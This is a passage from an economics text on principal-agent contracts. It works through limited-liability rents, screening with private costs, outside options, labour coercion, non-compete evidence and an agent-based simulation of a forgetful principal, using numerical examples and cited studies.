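which is largest at b = 50. He then works at 0.25 and expected output is 25. The bonus costs her 12.5 on average, so she keeps 12.5. His effort costs him 6.25, which leaves him a rent of 6.25. The other 6.25 of the first-best surplus is lost.

He earns a rent because the bonus has to pay for his last and hardest bit of effort, and it pays for the easier bits at the same rate. On average it comes to twice what his effort costs him. With pay floored at zero, she cannot take the excess back as a fee, so she treats it as part of the price of effort and buys less:

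| Bonus | Effort | Principal | Agent's rent | Lost surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 8 | 16 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 40 | 0.2 | 12 | 4 | 9 |

Cutting the bonus from 100 to 90 reduces surplus by only 0.25 but lowers the rent by 4.75. Sappington (1983) gives the general reason in *Limited Liability Contracts*. At the first-best, the last bit of output is worth just what it costs to produce, so a small cut in output loses almost no surplus but lowers the rent by much more. A principal who has to pay such a rent will therefore always give up some surplus to reduce it.

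Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo solve the same model for a success worth x and an effort cost of ve²/2. The principal gets x²/(4v), half the first-best surplus of x²/(2v), and the agent gets x²/(8v), a quarter of it. The remaining quarter is lost. (They print the first-best effort as x/(2v), which is the effort under the floor. It should be x/v.) These shares don't depend on the numbers in the example, but they do depend on how steeply the cost of effort rises. If the effort cost were 100e³, she would get about 58 per cent of the first-best surplus and he would get about 19 per cent. The shares also require that his outside option be worth no more than his rent, which is 6.25 in the example.

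An agent with some money of his own can pay the principal a fee, which reduces his rent. If he can lose up to 5, she keeps the bonus at 50 and charges him 5, which leaves him 1.25 and gives her 17.5. Once he can lose 6.25, he gets no rent. If he can lose more than that, she raises the bonus and the fee together and keeps the whole gain. For instance, if he can lose 16, she sets a bonus of 80, charges 16 and earns 24.

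### When she settles for low effort

A floor on pay does not always give the agent a rent. In the earlier example, the agent can choose only between a 0.5 chance of success, at a cost of 25, and a 0.2 chance, at a cost of 4. Laffont and Martimort show that without fines the principal can induce high effort only through the reward for success. The bonus must be at least 70, where the agent gets 10 from either effort level (0.5 × 70 − 25 = 0.2 × 70 − 4 = 10). That would leave him a rent of 10 and her a profit of 15. A bonus of 20 just covers his cost of low effort and earns her 16, so she chooses that instead. He gets nothing above his outside option, and the total surplus is 9 lower than it would be with high effort.

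If she could fine him 2 for a failure, a reward of 68 would be enough for high effort. She would earn 17 and he would keep 8. In this case the agent gains from having a little to lose, because it makes motivating him worthwhile for the principal. The gain disappears as his wealth grows, and his rent is zero again if he can lose 10.

Ronen and Yaari find a similar threshold for a risk-averse agent. If the utility of the lowest permitted pay is above a critical level, the agent earns a rent, and the harder it is to induce effort, the larger the rent.

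### Paying for the most telling result

When there are more than two possible results, a principal facing a risk-neutral agent and a floor wants to put the whole reward where it is least likely to go to a shirker. With two levels of effort, Laffont and Martimort show that she pays only for the one result that hard work makes most likely relative to shirking. If a hard worker produces that result with probability π₁ and a shirker with probability π₀, and hard work costs ψ more than shirking, which costs nothing, the agent's rent is

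π₀ψ/(π₁ − π₀).

The rent is what the agent would expect to collect by shirking. He will work only if working leaves him at least as well off, so the principal cannot push him below that amount.

The formula allows a scheme similar to Mirrlees's, with rare prizes instead of rare penalties. In the earlier example, output is normally distributed and averages 50 if the agent works and 40 if he shirks. An agent who works produces more than 90 once in 32,000 tries, and one who shirks does so once in 3.5 million. A prize paid only for output above 90, worth about 32,000 times the cost of effort, leaves the agent a rent of less than 1 per cent of that cost. A minimum level of pay therefore does little for a risk-neutral agent if the prize has no upper limit.

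The principal may not be able to pay out more than the project has produced. Robert Innes's 1990 model, as Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo present it, adds this ceiling, so that pay lies between zero and output. The best contract then tends towards an extreme they call "live-or-die", in which the agent gets all of the output if it exceeds some threshold and nothing otherwise. Near the threshold, both sides have a reason to cheat. An agent whose output is slightly short could borrow to make up the difference, and a principal who sees output slightly above the threshold would gain if some of it disappeared. Innes therefore also considers contracts under which the principal's profit never falls as output rises. The best of these is a debt contract, under which the principal takes the first z of output, or all of it if there is less than z, and the agent keeps the rest.

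This can save her money compared with a commission. Suppose output is 0, 50 or 100, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 if the agent works and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 if he shirks. Working costs him 9. A commission has to be 30 per cent to make him work, which leaves him a rent of 9 and her a profit of 42. If she instead takes the first 70 of output, he gets 30 when output is 100 and nothing otherwise. He still works, but his rent is 3 and her profit is 48. His rent is higher under the commission because it also pays him for an output of 50, which is just as likely if he shirks.

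If working cost him 18, she would need to pay 60 for an output of 100. She would then keep 40 of it, less than the 50 she keeps when output is only 50, so Innes's condition rules this out. The best debt contract gives her the first 40 of output and raises his rent from 6 to 10. (In the running example, the bonus of 50 is itself a debt contract with z = 50.)

### Efficiency wages

Labour economists call pay of this kind an efficiency wage. The employer pays more than the worker could get elsewhere, because otherwise the worker would shirk. The best-known version is a 1984 model by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, in which the employer catches shirkers only some of the time and can do nothing worse than dismiss them. If shirking saves the worker effort worth 10 and carries a one in four chance of being caught, keeping the job has to be worth at least 40 more to him than losing it.

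If all employers have to pay this premium, they hire fewer people than want to work at that wage. The resulting unemployment helps make dismissal costly, since without it a sacked worker could immediately find an equally good job. The unemployed would accept less, but an employer who hired them for less would expect them to shirk. Competition for the worker's job therefore doesn't eliminate his rent.

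### How bad can it get?

The principal gets half of the first-best in the running example. Computer scientists have asked how low her share can go. They usually assume that the agent is risk-neutral and that his pay can't fall below zero. One reason for this floor, as *Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) explains, is that it rules out trivial but unrealistic answers such as selling him the job.

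Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, prove that if the agent has n possible actions, one of them free, the principal can always secure at least 1/n of the first-best surplus with a simple commission. *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) constructs cases in which no contract of any shape gets her much more than that. An example with three levels of effort follows the same pattern. A success is worth 10,000 and a failure nothing:

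| Chance of success | Expected output | Cost of effort | Surplus | Commission needed | Principal | Agent's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 100 | 98.01 | 1.99 | 99% | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 9,997.02 | 2.98 | 99.99% | 1 | 1.98 |

The principal ends up with 1, about a third of the 2.98 available, whichever effort she pays for. If she pays for the highest effort, a failure would prove that the agent had not exerted it, but she cannot use this proof because she cannot fine him.

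The table also shows why her share cannot fall below 1/n. Each step up in effort adds to the surplus, here by 1, 0.99 and 0.99. At the commission that makes him just willing to take a step, his extra pay exactly covers his extra cost, so she keeps all the extra surplus. She also keeps her part of the output he would have produced anyway. She can therefore always earn at least as much as the largest step adds, and the largest of n steps adds at least 1/n of the total surplus.

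For three steps to be nearly equal, expected output has to increase by a factor of 100 at each step while the surplus barely changes. Dütting and colleagues show that even with very many actions, the worst case grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the highest to the lowest expected output, or of the highest to the lowest cost. They doubt that many standard applications combine numerous actions with huge ranges of both expected output and cost.

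Insisting on a simple contract can also create a rent. In one example, the agent can produce 1 for free or 3 at a cost of 4/3, each with certainty. Paying him 4/3 for an output of 3 gives the principal the whole surplus of 5/3. A commission must be two-thirds of output to get him to produce 3, which leaves her 1 and gives him 2/3 after his cost. If she must offer one common contract to n agents, *Anonymous Contracts* finds that in the worst case the ratio of total surplus to her earnings grows like the logarithm of n times the ratio between the agents' highest and lowest chances of success, up to a limit of order n.

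### Choosing what the principal sees

So far, the principal's only evidence about effort has been output. In *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*, Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) let a third party, such as a regulator, decide what evidence the principal gets. She then offers the contract that suits her best, but pay can depend only on that evidence. This might fit a long project whose output appears years after the agent has been paid.

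If the agent is risk-neutral and his pay cannot fall below zero, the third party can bring about nearly any division of the surplus. There are only two conditions. The agent must get at least his outside option of zero. The principal must get at least zero, and at least the surplus from the least costly work the agent could do, since she can always have that work done for a flat wage.

A pass-fail test is enough. In the running example, suppose the agent always passes if he works at 0.5 or more, and passes with probability 2/7 if he works less. The principal's best contract pays him 35 for a pass. He gets 35 − 25 = 10 by working at 0.5, and 2/7 × 35 = 10 by doing nothing, so he is willing to work. If she offered less, he would do nothing. She gets 50 − 35 = 15. Both do better than under the bonus of 50, which gives her 12.5 and him 6.25.

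The third party divides the surplus by choosing how often a shirking agent passes the test. If he never passes, the principal pays 25 and keeps the whole surplus. If he passes half the time, she must pay 50, and the whole surplus goes to the agent. Effort stays at its first-best level anywhere between these two cases. With a risk-averse agent, Babichenko and colleagues find a wider range of outcomes, because the test can also expose him to risk, which uses up part of the surplus.

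### Private knowledge of costs

The agent can also earn a rent when there is no hidden effort. Suppose the principal buys a quantity q that she can count, and values it at 20q − q²/2. The agent's cost per unit is either 4 or 8, with equal probability. He knows his cost before he signs the contract, but the principal does not.

When the principal has q units, an extra unit is worth 20 − q to her, so the first-best quantity is 16 if the agent's unit cost is 4 and 12 if it is 8. The surplus is 128 at the low cost and 72 at the high cost, an average of 100 if the two are equally likely. If she knew his cost, she would pay him 64 for 16 units or 96 for 12, which just covers his cost, and keep the whole surplus.

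If the principal doesn't know the agent's cost and offers both deals, a low-cost agent takes the one meant for a high-cost agent. He spends 48 to make 12 units and is paid 96, so he keeps 48, while the deal meant for him would leave him nothing. To get 16 units from him, she has to pay his cost of 64 plus 48, or 112. The extra 48 is his information rent, which he gets because he knows his cost and she doesn't. It equals the cost difference of 4 per unit multiplied by the quantity she asks of a high-cost agent. The high-cost agent gets no rent.

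She can therefore lower the low-cost agent's rent by buying less from the high-cost one:

| Quantity from the high-cost agent | Principal's average | Agent's average rent | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 | 79 | 20 | 1 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| 4 | 76 | 8 | 16 |
| 0 | 64 | 0 | 36 |

If the principal buys one unit less from a high-cost agent, she loses 12 − q when she meets one and saves 4 in rent when she meets a low-cost agent. The two types are equally likely, so she reduces q until 12 − q = 4, which gives 8 units. Her best menu offers 64 for 8 units or 96 for 16 units. On average, she gets 80 and the agent gets 16, for a total 4 below the first-best surplus. The low-cost agent still makes the first-best quantity, because changing it would not affect his rent.

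Laffont and Martimort give the general condition. If the chance of a low cost is ν, the unit costs are θ_L and θ_H, and S′(q) is the value of one more unit to the principal, the high-cost quantity satisfies

S′(q) = θ_H + (θ_H − θ_L) · ν/(1 − ν).

In the example this gives q = 12 − 4ν/(1 − ν). As low-cost agents become more common, the principal buys less from high-cost agents, and she stops buying from them once three in four agents are low-cost. Low-cost agents then earn no rent either, because their rent depended on her buying from high-cost agents.

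### Learning the cost after signing

If the agent signs before he knows his cost, the principal can charge him for the expected rent in advance. She lets him choose between 12 units for 96 and 16 units for 112, and charges an upfront fee of 24, the average rent. A risk-neutral agent accepts, and she gets the full surplus of 100 on average. But if his cost turns out to be high, he ends up 24 worse off than if he had never signed.

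In Sappington's model, the agent cannot be made to bear such a loss. He learns how productive he will be after signing but before choosing his effort, and he may leave without penalty once he knows. The principal therefore faces the same problem as if the agent had known his productivity before signing. In Sappington's numerical example, the agent has an equal chance of a good state, in which he is twice as productive, or a bad one. The principal asks for the efficient output of 2 in the good state but only 2/7 in the bad state, where the efficient output is 1/2. She gets about 91 per cent of the first-best surplus and the agent gets about 5 per cent.

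The agent's rent shrinks as the loss he can bear grows. In the quantity example, an agent who can lose 10 keeps an average rent of 6, and the principal gets 90. If he can lose 20, his rent is zero and she buys 10 units from him when his cost is high, which gives her 99. If he can lose 24, she gets 100.

The principal may also have to leave the agent a rent when effort is hidden. According to *Buying Opinions*, if the agent alone sees his output and may then quit, no contract can give him less than his outside option after any result. The principal must therefore leave him a rent to get more than the lowest effort.

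### Taking the rent back with a signal

Even if the agent knows his cost when he signs, the principal may be able to leave him no rent. To do so, she needs a verifiable signal that is correlated with his cost and appears after he has chosen a deal, such as the price of fuel in his district. Laffont and Martimort trace this result to Riordan and Sappington (1988), and its extension to many agents to Crémer and McLean (1988). With many agents, one agent's report of his cost can serve as the signal about another's.

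Suppose the signal matches the agent's true cost 75 per cent of the time. The principal goes back to the first-best quantities, 16 units for 64 or 12 for 96, and attaches a bet to the 12-unit deal. The agent gets 24 more if the signal points to a high cost and pays a fine of 72 if it points to a low one. For a high-cost agent the bet is fair, because 0.75 × 24 = 0.25 × 72. A low-cost agent who took this deal would win the bet only a quarter of the time and lose 48 on average, which cancels the 48 he would have gained by pretending. He does no better than with the deal meant for him, so the principal can keep the whole surplus of 100.

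She can do this with any signal that is at all informative, if she makes the bet large enough:

| Accuracy of the signal | Bonus | Fine | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 54 | 100 |
| 75% | 24 | 72 | 100 |
| 60% | 96 | 144 | 100 |
| 51% | 1,176 | 1,224 | 100 |

The bottom row is hard to believe. The signal is barely better than a coin toss and the job is worth 100 on average, yet the principal extracts everything by having an honest agent gamble more than a thousand on the outcome.

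This works only if the contract refers to the signal. If the principal sees a 75 per cent signal before making her offer but cannot write it into the contract, it only changes her guess about the agent's cost. After a low-cost signal she stops dealing with high-cost agents, and after a high-cost signal she buys about 10.7 units from them. She averages about 85, the agent gets 5, and about 9 of surplus is lost, instead of 4 with no signal.

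### Where the bets fail

When fines are limited, the low-cost agent earns a rent again. Suppose the high-cost agent can lose at most 30. With a 75 per cent signal, the largest fair bet is a bonus of 10 against a fine of 30, which costs a low-cost agent who pretends to have high costs 20 on average. The principal goes back to buying 8 units from a high-cost agent, and the low-cost agent's rent falls from 32 to 12. The principal averages 90 and the agent 6. With a 60 per cent signal, the bet costs a pretender only 10, and the principal averages 85. Ronen and Yaari report that Demougin and Garvie (1991) found this more generally. Earlier studies had reached the puzzling conclusion that signal quality made no difference to efficiency, but once payments have a floor, a better signal raises both production and welfare.

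A risk-averse agent causes the principal a similar problem even if he could pay any fine. The bet has an expected value of zero for an honest high-cost agent, but he dislikes the risk, so she has to pay him a risk premium to accept it. The bet adds a standard deviation of about 42 to his pay when the signal is 75 per cent accurate, and about 1,200 when it is 51 per cent accurate. As the signal gets weaker, the premium soon exceeds the rent that the bet was meant to save. She does better with a smaller bet that leaves the low-cost agent some of his rent. Sappington, like Laffont and Martimort, notes that the two obstacles are similar. An agent whose losses are capped is like one who is risk-neutral up to the cap and infinitely averse to any larger loss.

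She can also check the agent's claim directly. Laffont and Martimort show that she needs to audit only agents who claim a high cost, and should threaten liars with the largest fine available. If the largest fine is 40 and an audit always finds the truth, auditing a quarter of these claims lowers the low-cost agent's rent from 32 to 22. But if the threat works, every agent who claims a high cost is telling the truth, and since an audit costs money, she would rather skip it. An agent who expects her to skip it will lie, so the threat works only if she can commit to carrying it out.

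The principal must also commit to the menu in the same way. An agent who chooses the 16-unit deal reveals that his cost is low, and the principal would then like to pay him 64 instead of 96. If he expects her to do that, or to cut his pay in later contracts, he has a reason to take the 8-unit deal and hide his cost.

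## What does a better outside option change?

In most of the examples so far, the agent's outside option has been worth nothing. If he has another offer, the principal has to match it, and how much this costs her depends on whether she can charge him for the job.

### With and without a floor under pay

In the running example, a success is worth 100 and effort e costs the agent 100e². A principal who can charge any fee sells him the job for 25 − U, where U is the value of his outside option. Each one-unit increase in U therefore moves one unit from her to him, and his effort stays at 0.5.

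If the agent's pay cannot go below zero, a small improvement in his outside option does not change either side's payoff. The principal's best bonus is still 50, which gives him 6.25, so he accepts it whether his alternative is worth 0 or 6. The better alternative only reduces his rent, from 6.25 to 0.25.

Once his alternative is worth more than 6.25, he turns down a bonus of 50. A bonus of b is worth b²/400 to him after his cost of effort, so she has to offer b = 20√U. This leaves her a profit of

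b(100 − b)/200 = 10√U − 2U.

The principal prefers raising the bonus above 50 to adding a fixed wage, until the bonus reaches 100. Either can give the agent the same amount, but only a higher bonus makes him work harder.

| Outside option | Bonus | Effort | Principal's profit | Agent's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 6.25 | 50 | 0.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 18.75 |
| 9 | 60 | 0.3 | 12 | 9 | 21 |
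| 16 | 80 | 0.4 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 25 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

Raising the agent's outside option from 6.25 to 9 gives him 2.75 more and costs the principal only 0.5, because his extra effort produces most of that gain. The cost to her of each extra unit rises from almost nothing at 6.25 to a third of a unit at 9, three-quarters at 16 and a full unit at 25, where he already works at the first-best level.

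The total in the last column does not subtract the value of the alternative the agent turns down. Subtracting it would give 12.5 (for an alternative worth exactly 6.25), 12, 8 and 0 in the four rows. So a better alternative makes the agent's contract more efficient but leaves less to gain from signing it.

The agent's own money affects his effort in the same way as a better outside option. If he can lose W, the principal charges him W for the job, so the bonus must be worth U + W to him. When U + W is between 6.25 and 25, his effort is √(U + W)/10. An agent who has an outside option worth 4 and can lose 5 chooses an effort of 0.3, as does a penniless agent with an outside option worth 9, but the principal earns 17 from the first and 12 from the second.

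### An alternative that grows with the work

In the table, the agent gives up his alternative when he signs. A scientist, however, can sign, make a discovery on the project and then leave with what he has learned. Englmaier, Muehlheusser and Roider (2012), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts under Moral Hazard*, study a risk-neutral agent whose pay cannot go below zero. After he has made his effort, he sees how the project is going and may then quit.

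If the agent can leave once the result is known, and what he can earn elsewhere does not depend on his effort, the principal adds that amount to his pay after every result. The gap between his pay for success and failure stays the same, and so does his effort. This differs from the table above because he can now leave after a failure, so she has to match his alternative in that case as well as on average.

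The agent's effort does change if working harder also improves his outside option. Suppose a success is worth 300 to the principal, a failure 250, and an unfinished project nothing. Effort still costs him 100e², and after exerting effort e he can leave and take his knowledge to a rival, who will pay him 200e. If he had to stay, she would offer a bonus of 25 for success. He would choose e = 0.125 and get about 1.6, and she would get about 253.

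If the agent is free to leave, he can sign, work at e = 1 and leave with 200, which is 100 after his cost of effort. The principal has to make staying worth at least as much. Her best contract pays 93.75 after a failure and 143.75 after a success. The gap of 50 is exactly what a success adds to output, so he chooses e = 0.25, the first-best effort. He gets 100 after his cost of effort, and she gets about 156.

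At that effort, his knowledge would fetch only 50 from the rival, much less than she pays him even after a failure. She pays him more because if she offered much less, he would work for the rival's benefit from the start. He could get 100 that way regardless of the details of her contract. She keeps any surplus above that 100, so she wants the surplus to be as large as possible. With an ordinary pay floor, by contrast, she held effort down because more effort meant more rent for him.

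The efficiency gain here is only about 1.6, while about 97 moves from the principal to the agent. The principal would therefore pay for a non-compete agreement, a clause that stops the agent from joining a rival, even though enforcing it would halve his effort. Englmaier and colleagues see their first-best result as some support for courts that refuse to enforce such clauses.

The result holds only when effort does not matter too much to output. When it matters more, the principal settles for less than the first-best effort, and she may prefer to let the agent go after a failure. A better outside option can then leave him worse off. Suppose a success is worth 1,000 and a failure 320, and she pays him only for success. If the rival's offer rises from 210e to 300e, where e is his effort, his payoff falls from about 295 to 264 and hers from about 590 to 528. He takes the rival's offer only when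 the project fails, so a better offer reduces his loss from failure. His bonus then has less effect on his effort, and she cuts it from 395 to 350.

Letting the agent leave wastes the 320 that the failed project would still have been worth to the principal. At that point, both would gain from a new deal that kept him. Englmaier and colleagues show that if she cannot commit to refusing such a deal, she may as well offer a contract that always keeps him.

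### An employer who worsens the alternative

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, study a principal who can spend money to make it worse for an agent to refuse her contract. They call this spending "guns", but it also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that side with her. If she chooses a level g, an agent who refuses gets ū − g instead of ū. He owns nothing, so she cannot charge him for the job, but she can punish him for failing at no cost to herself.

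In the running example, her best contracts would be:

| Outside option after coercion | Pay for success | Punishment for failure | Effort | Agent's average pay | Principal, before the cost of coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 58 | 2 | 0.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| 0 | 55.6 | 11.1 | 0.33 | 18.5 | 14.8 |
| −12 | 52 | 28 | 0.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |

The agent's payoff equals his outside option in every row. Here he works less hard when his alternative is better, the opposite of what happened without punishments. When his alternative improves by 1, the principal can make him 1 better off after each result, which leaves his incentives unchanged. After a failure she does this by punishing him less, which is free. After a success she has to pay him 1 more. The improvement therefore costs her more the more often he succeeds, and she responds by asking for less effort. (This holds in the example until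 his alternative is worth about 8.6. By then she has no punishment left to withdraw, and effort rises with the alternative as before.)

For the same reason, worsening the agent's alternative saves the employer money each time he succeeds, so coercion is worth most to an employer who wants hard work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion raises effort and always lowers total welfare. In the example, lowering the agent's payoff from 0 to −12 gains the employer only 4.4, before she pays for the coercion. Much of the difference between his loss and her gain comes from punishment, which hurts him and earns her nothing.

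The worker's average pay rises from 18.5 to 20.8, even though he is much worse off. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite historical and modern findings that forced labourers often receive nearly as much as comparable free workers. In their model, workers can receive this much and still have very low welfare, so pay alone is a poor measure of how much a coercive principal extracts. A worker also does worse with a more productive employer, who has more reason to coerce him.

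One employer's coercion also harms other employers' workers, because a worker who escapes may end up with another coercive employer. If half of the workers who escape end up with one, each unit of average coercion lowers everyone's outside option by one unit.

Historians disagree about whether a shortage of workers encourages forced labour, and the model allows for both answers. A shortage can raise the price of what workers produce, which makes their effort, and therefore coercion, more valuable. It can also raise wages in towns where workers might flee, which makes coercion less attractive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that higher crop prices mattered more in Eastern Europe, where serfdom spread as the population fell.

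### Do wages follow outside options?

This is hard to test because nobody observes the jobs a worker could have had, and people with good alternatives are often good at their current job too. *Outside Options in the Labor Market* (Caldwell and Danieli, 2022) estimates a worker's alternatives from where similar people work. Its index, built from German records that link workers to employers, is high when people of similar training, age, sex and place of residence work in many kinds of jobs. A worker with an average score has as wide a range of options as someone equally likely to work in any of 0.8 per cent of all jobs. For a worker one standard deviation above average, the figure is 2.1 per cent.

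A test of the index followed 13,404 workers who lost their jobs in 581 mass layoffs. Among workers laid off by the same employer, those who scored one unit (about one standard deviation) higher on the index had recovered an extra 10 per cent of their old earnings a year later.

Caldwell and Danieli found that having 10 per cent more outside options raised workers' wages by about 1.7 per cent. They compared people who worked in the same industry in 2004 but lived in different parts of Germany. Some lived near other industries that then grew nationally, which gave them more options for reasons unrelated to their own performance. Growth in those industries could also raise wages by bringing in customers, but the effect was at least as large in exporting industries, which depend less on local customers.

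People who changed employers gained more than those who stayed, probably because they also found jobs that suited them better, so only part of the gain comes from a stronger position with the same employer. Women had fewer outside options than comparable men, and Caldwell and Danieli attribute about a fifth of the German gender pay gap to this. Commuting and moving were a greater burden for women, which accounted for all of the difference in options.

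In *Outside Options and Labor Supply*, Caldwell and Oehlsen (2026) combined randomised pay offers to Uber drivers with a natural experiment that gave some drivers access to a competing platform. With access, drivers were nearly twice as responsive to Uber's pay when deciding how much to work for Uber. From these responses, Caldwell and Oehlsen calculated that a profit-maximising firm would set pay 68 per cent below the value of a driver's work if there were no competitor, and about 50 per cent below if there were one.

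### The Austrian puzzle

Unemployment benefits seem to offer a cleaner test, since a government can change a worker's alternative without changing his job. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment*, Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues (2020) studied four Austrian reforms, in 1976, 1985, 1989 and 2001. Each raised benefits only for workers in certain salary ranges, by as much as 28 per cent in 1985. The researchers compared wage growth among employed people whose potential benefits had risen with wage growth among those whose benefits had not changed. Austria suits the test well because even workers who quit can claim benefits, after a 28-day wait.

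Wages rose by less than 1 cent for each extra dollar of benefits, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 3 cents.

The usual bargaining model, named after the mathematician John Nash, gives a very different answer. The worker gets his outside option plus a fixed share φ of whatever the job produces above it. If the job produces p and his outside option is Ω, his wage is

w = φp + (1 − φ)Ω.

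Earlier studies had found that when a firm becomes more productive, its workers get about 10 cents of each extra dollar, which suggests that φ is about 0.1. The outside option then has a weight of 0.9.

Benefits are only part of that outside option, because most people who lose a job find another. Jäger and colleagues estimate that Austrian workers could expect to spend a fraction τ of about 0.104 of the time after leaving a job on benefits. But higher benefits would also raise the wage in the next job, which improves the outside option again. Allowing for this, a dollar of benefits should raise wages by

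(1 − φ)τ / (1 − (1 − φ)(1 − τ)) = 0.48 dollars.

If the calculation also allows for time out of work without benefits, the figure falls to about 0.24, still many times the observed response.

This result is hard to reconcile with the evidence on firm productivity, because the two require opposite values of φ. Wages respond little to the firm's productivity, which suggests that workers have hardly any bargaining power and get little more than their outside option. But then their wages should rise a lot when their outside option improves. For the formula to give a response as small as 3 cents, φ would have to be about 0.77. The standard principal-agent model fits the evidence even less well. In that model, the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that holds the agent to his outside option, so φ is zero and the wage should rise by the full dollar.

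Jäger and colleagues tested several possible reasons why wages barely responded to better unemployment benefits. They found no effect after two years, or among people newly hired out of unemployment, so slow wage adjustment does not seem to be the reason. Ignorance of the benefits also seems unlikely, because a survey suggests that Austrians know what they could claim, and the wages of people who had often dealt with the benefit system showed no large response. Firms whose workers had gained more on average did not raise pay by anything close to the predicted amount, which is evidence against the explanation that unions bargain for everyone at once. The effect was also no larger for workers who could expect long spells on benefits.

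One remaining explanation is that the worker's real alternative is another job. An employer who knows the worker would never choose unemployment has no reason to raise pay when benefits rise. This would reconcile the Austrian result with the German one, but it doesn't explain why people hired out of unemployment, who had no other job to fall back on, gained so little. Another possibility is that each side threatens to keep haggling rather than walk away, so the alternative to a quick deal is a delayed one.

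A floor under pay could also produce the result, as it does in the running example while the outside option is worth less than 6.25. Efficiency wages do not have the same effect, because higher benefits make workers less afraid of dismissal, so the employer would have to pay more to prevent shirking.

### What non-competes do to pay

A non-compete removes what seems to be a worker's most important alternative, a job with a rival. Johnson, Lavetti and Lipsitz (2023), in *The Labor Market Effects of Legal Restrictions on Worker Mobility*, tracked how readily courts in each American state would enforce these clauses between 1991 and 2014. About 90 per cent of the changes in enforcement came from court rulings, which are less likely than new laws to respond to the local economy. Moving from weak enforcement (the 25th percentile) to strict enforcement (the 75th) lowered the average worker's earnings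 by about 2 per cent.

That average includes all workers, most of whom have not signed a non-compete. Survey estimates of the share who have range from 11 to 47 per cent. Johnson and colleagues found that stricter enforcement in one state also lowered earnings just across the border, within the same local labour market. They attribute this to employers making fewer offers to all workers when fewer people change jobs. They estimate that making non-competes unenforceable nationwide would raise average earnings by between 3.5 and 13.7 per cent. The range is wide because they had to extrapolate from smaller changes in state law.

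Other patterns in the data suggest that outside options are the cause. The losses were larger in occupations that people rarely leave for another line of work, and in industries where they rarely move to another state. Where enforcement was weak, a worker's current pay depended on the best job market since he was hired, as it would if he had used other offers to get a rise or a better job. Where enforcement was strict, his pay depended on the job market when he was hired.

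Most of the evidence on non-competes concerns how strictly states enforce them, not who has signed one (Potter, Kurmann and Hobijn, 2026, *The Impact of Non-Competes on Wages and Job Tenure*). In a field experiment reported in *Clause and Effect* (2026), two finance firms made about 14,000 offers of short-term contracts to freelance recruiters, with wages and non-competes assigned at random. Removing the clause increased movement between competing employers by 36 to 52 per cent and raised the recruiters' total earnings from the two firms. Short freelance contracts are an unusual setting, but random assignment means that the results can't be explained by differences in the kinds of workers who agree to the clause.

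In theory, an agent who understands a non-compete should not lose from signing it. He still has his alternatives when he signs, so the principal has to pay him to give them up. Johnson and colleagues cite a study of managers that partly fits this, in which those with non-competes started on higher pay but got smaller rises. They also note that some employers present the clause only after the worker has started, and that some workers do not know they are bound by one. In either case, the employer does not need to pay the worker for accepting the clause.

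## Can a badly informed principal do almost as well as a perfect one?

All the principals so far knew how luck affects output, and even one who could not tell a low-cost agent from a high-cost one knew how common each type was. In *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation*, Reinwald, Leitner and Wall study a principal who knows much less. She has to learn about luck from experience, may forget what she has learned, and finds a pay scheme by trial and error. These limits hurt her agent far more than they hurt her.

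The study is an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which every party follows fixed rules and the researchers observe the result. (In that phrase, "agent" means any simulated decision-maker, including the principal.)

### One round of the simulation

The agent's pay is a share of the output, with no fixed wage and no fee. Reinwald and colleagues call this share the premium parameter. The agent is risk-averse, and his outside option is worth zero. The principal knows his preferences and how much his effort adds to output, but she doesn't know how luck behaves, and she considers only three possible efforts at a time. A round goes like this:

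1. The principal forecasts luck by averaging her past estimates of it, as far back as she remembers.
2. She compares three efforts, the one she aimed for last time and two new ones that she draws at random, and picks the one that promises her the most.
3. She sets the premium parameter at the level that should lead the agent to choose this effort.
4. The agent makes his own forecast of luck and works out which effort is best for him. He accepts if this would give him at least his outside option.
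5. Luck adds to the output or subtracts from it, and the two of them divide the result.
6. The agent sees what the luck was. The principal has to estimate it, by subtracting from the output what the effort she aimed for would have produced.

The principal's estimate of luck is wrong whenever the agent's effort differs from what she intended. If she aimed for an effort that produces 80, but he works hard enough to produce 85 and luck adds another 5, she sees an output of 90 and records 10 as luck, although 5 of that came from his effort.

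The principal considers new efforts only from a limited range. In *Effects of limited and heterogeneous memory in hidden-action situations*, a shorter companion study by Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021), she draws them with equal probability from anywhere between two limits. The participation constraint sets the lower limit and the incentive constraint sets the upper one, so she never considers an effort that she thinks the agent would not choose.

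The principal and the agent could each remember 1, 3 or 5 rounds, or all of them, which makes 16 combinations. *ProjectSarah*, the study's code and data, lists three levels of noise, with a standard deviation of luck equal to 5, 25 or 45 per cent of benchmark output. The benchmark is the best contract for a fully informed principal who cannot see effort. Reinwald and colleagues ran each of the resulting 48 scenarios 700 times, with 20 rounds per run.

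### What each side lost

The principal's utility stayed close to the benchmark in every scenario, while the agent's was about 20 to 60 per cent below his benchmark. The agent lost more when luck was more variable and when the principal had a shorter memory, but the length of his own memory made no significant difference.

These figures come from the 2021 version of the study. Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2024) published a revised version, *Performance-based pay and limited information access*. Neugart and Westerhoff (2024), who edited the journal issue in which it appeared, summarise the findings similarly in *Special Issue on "Advancing Agent-Based Economics"*. However, they write that the best sharing rule does not always emerge, while the 2021 abstract states that it does not emerge.

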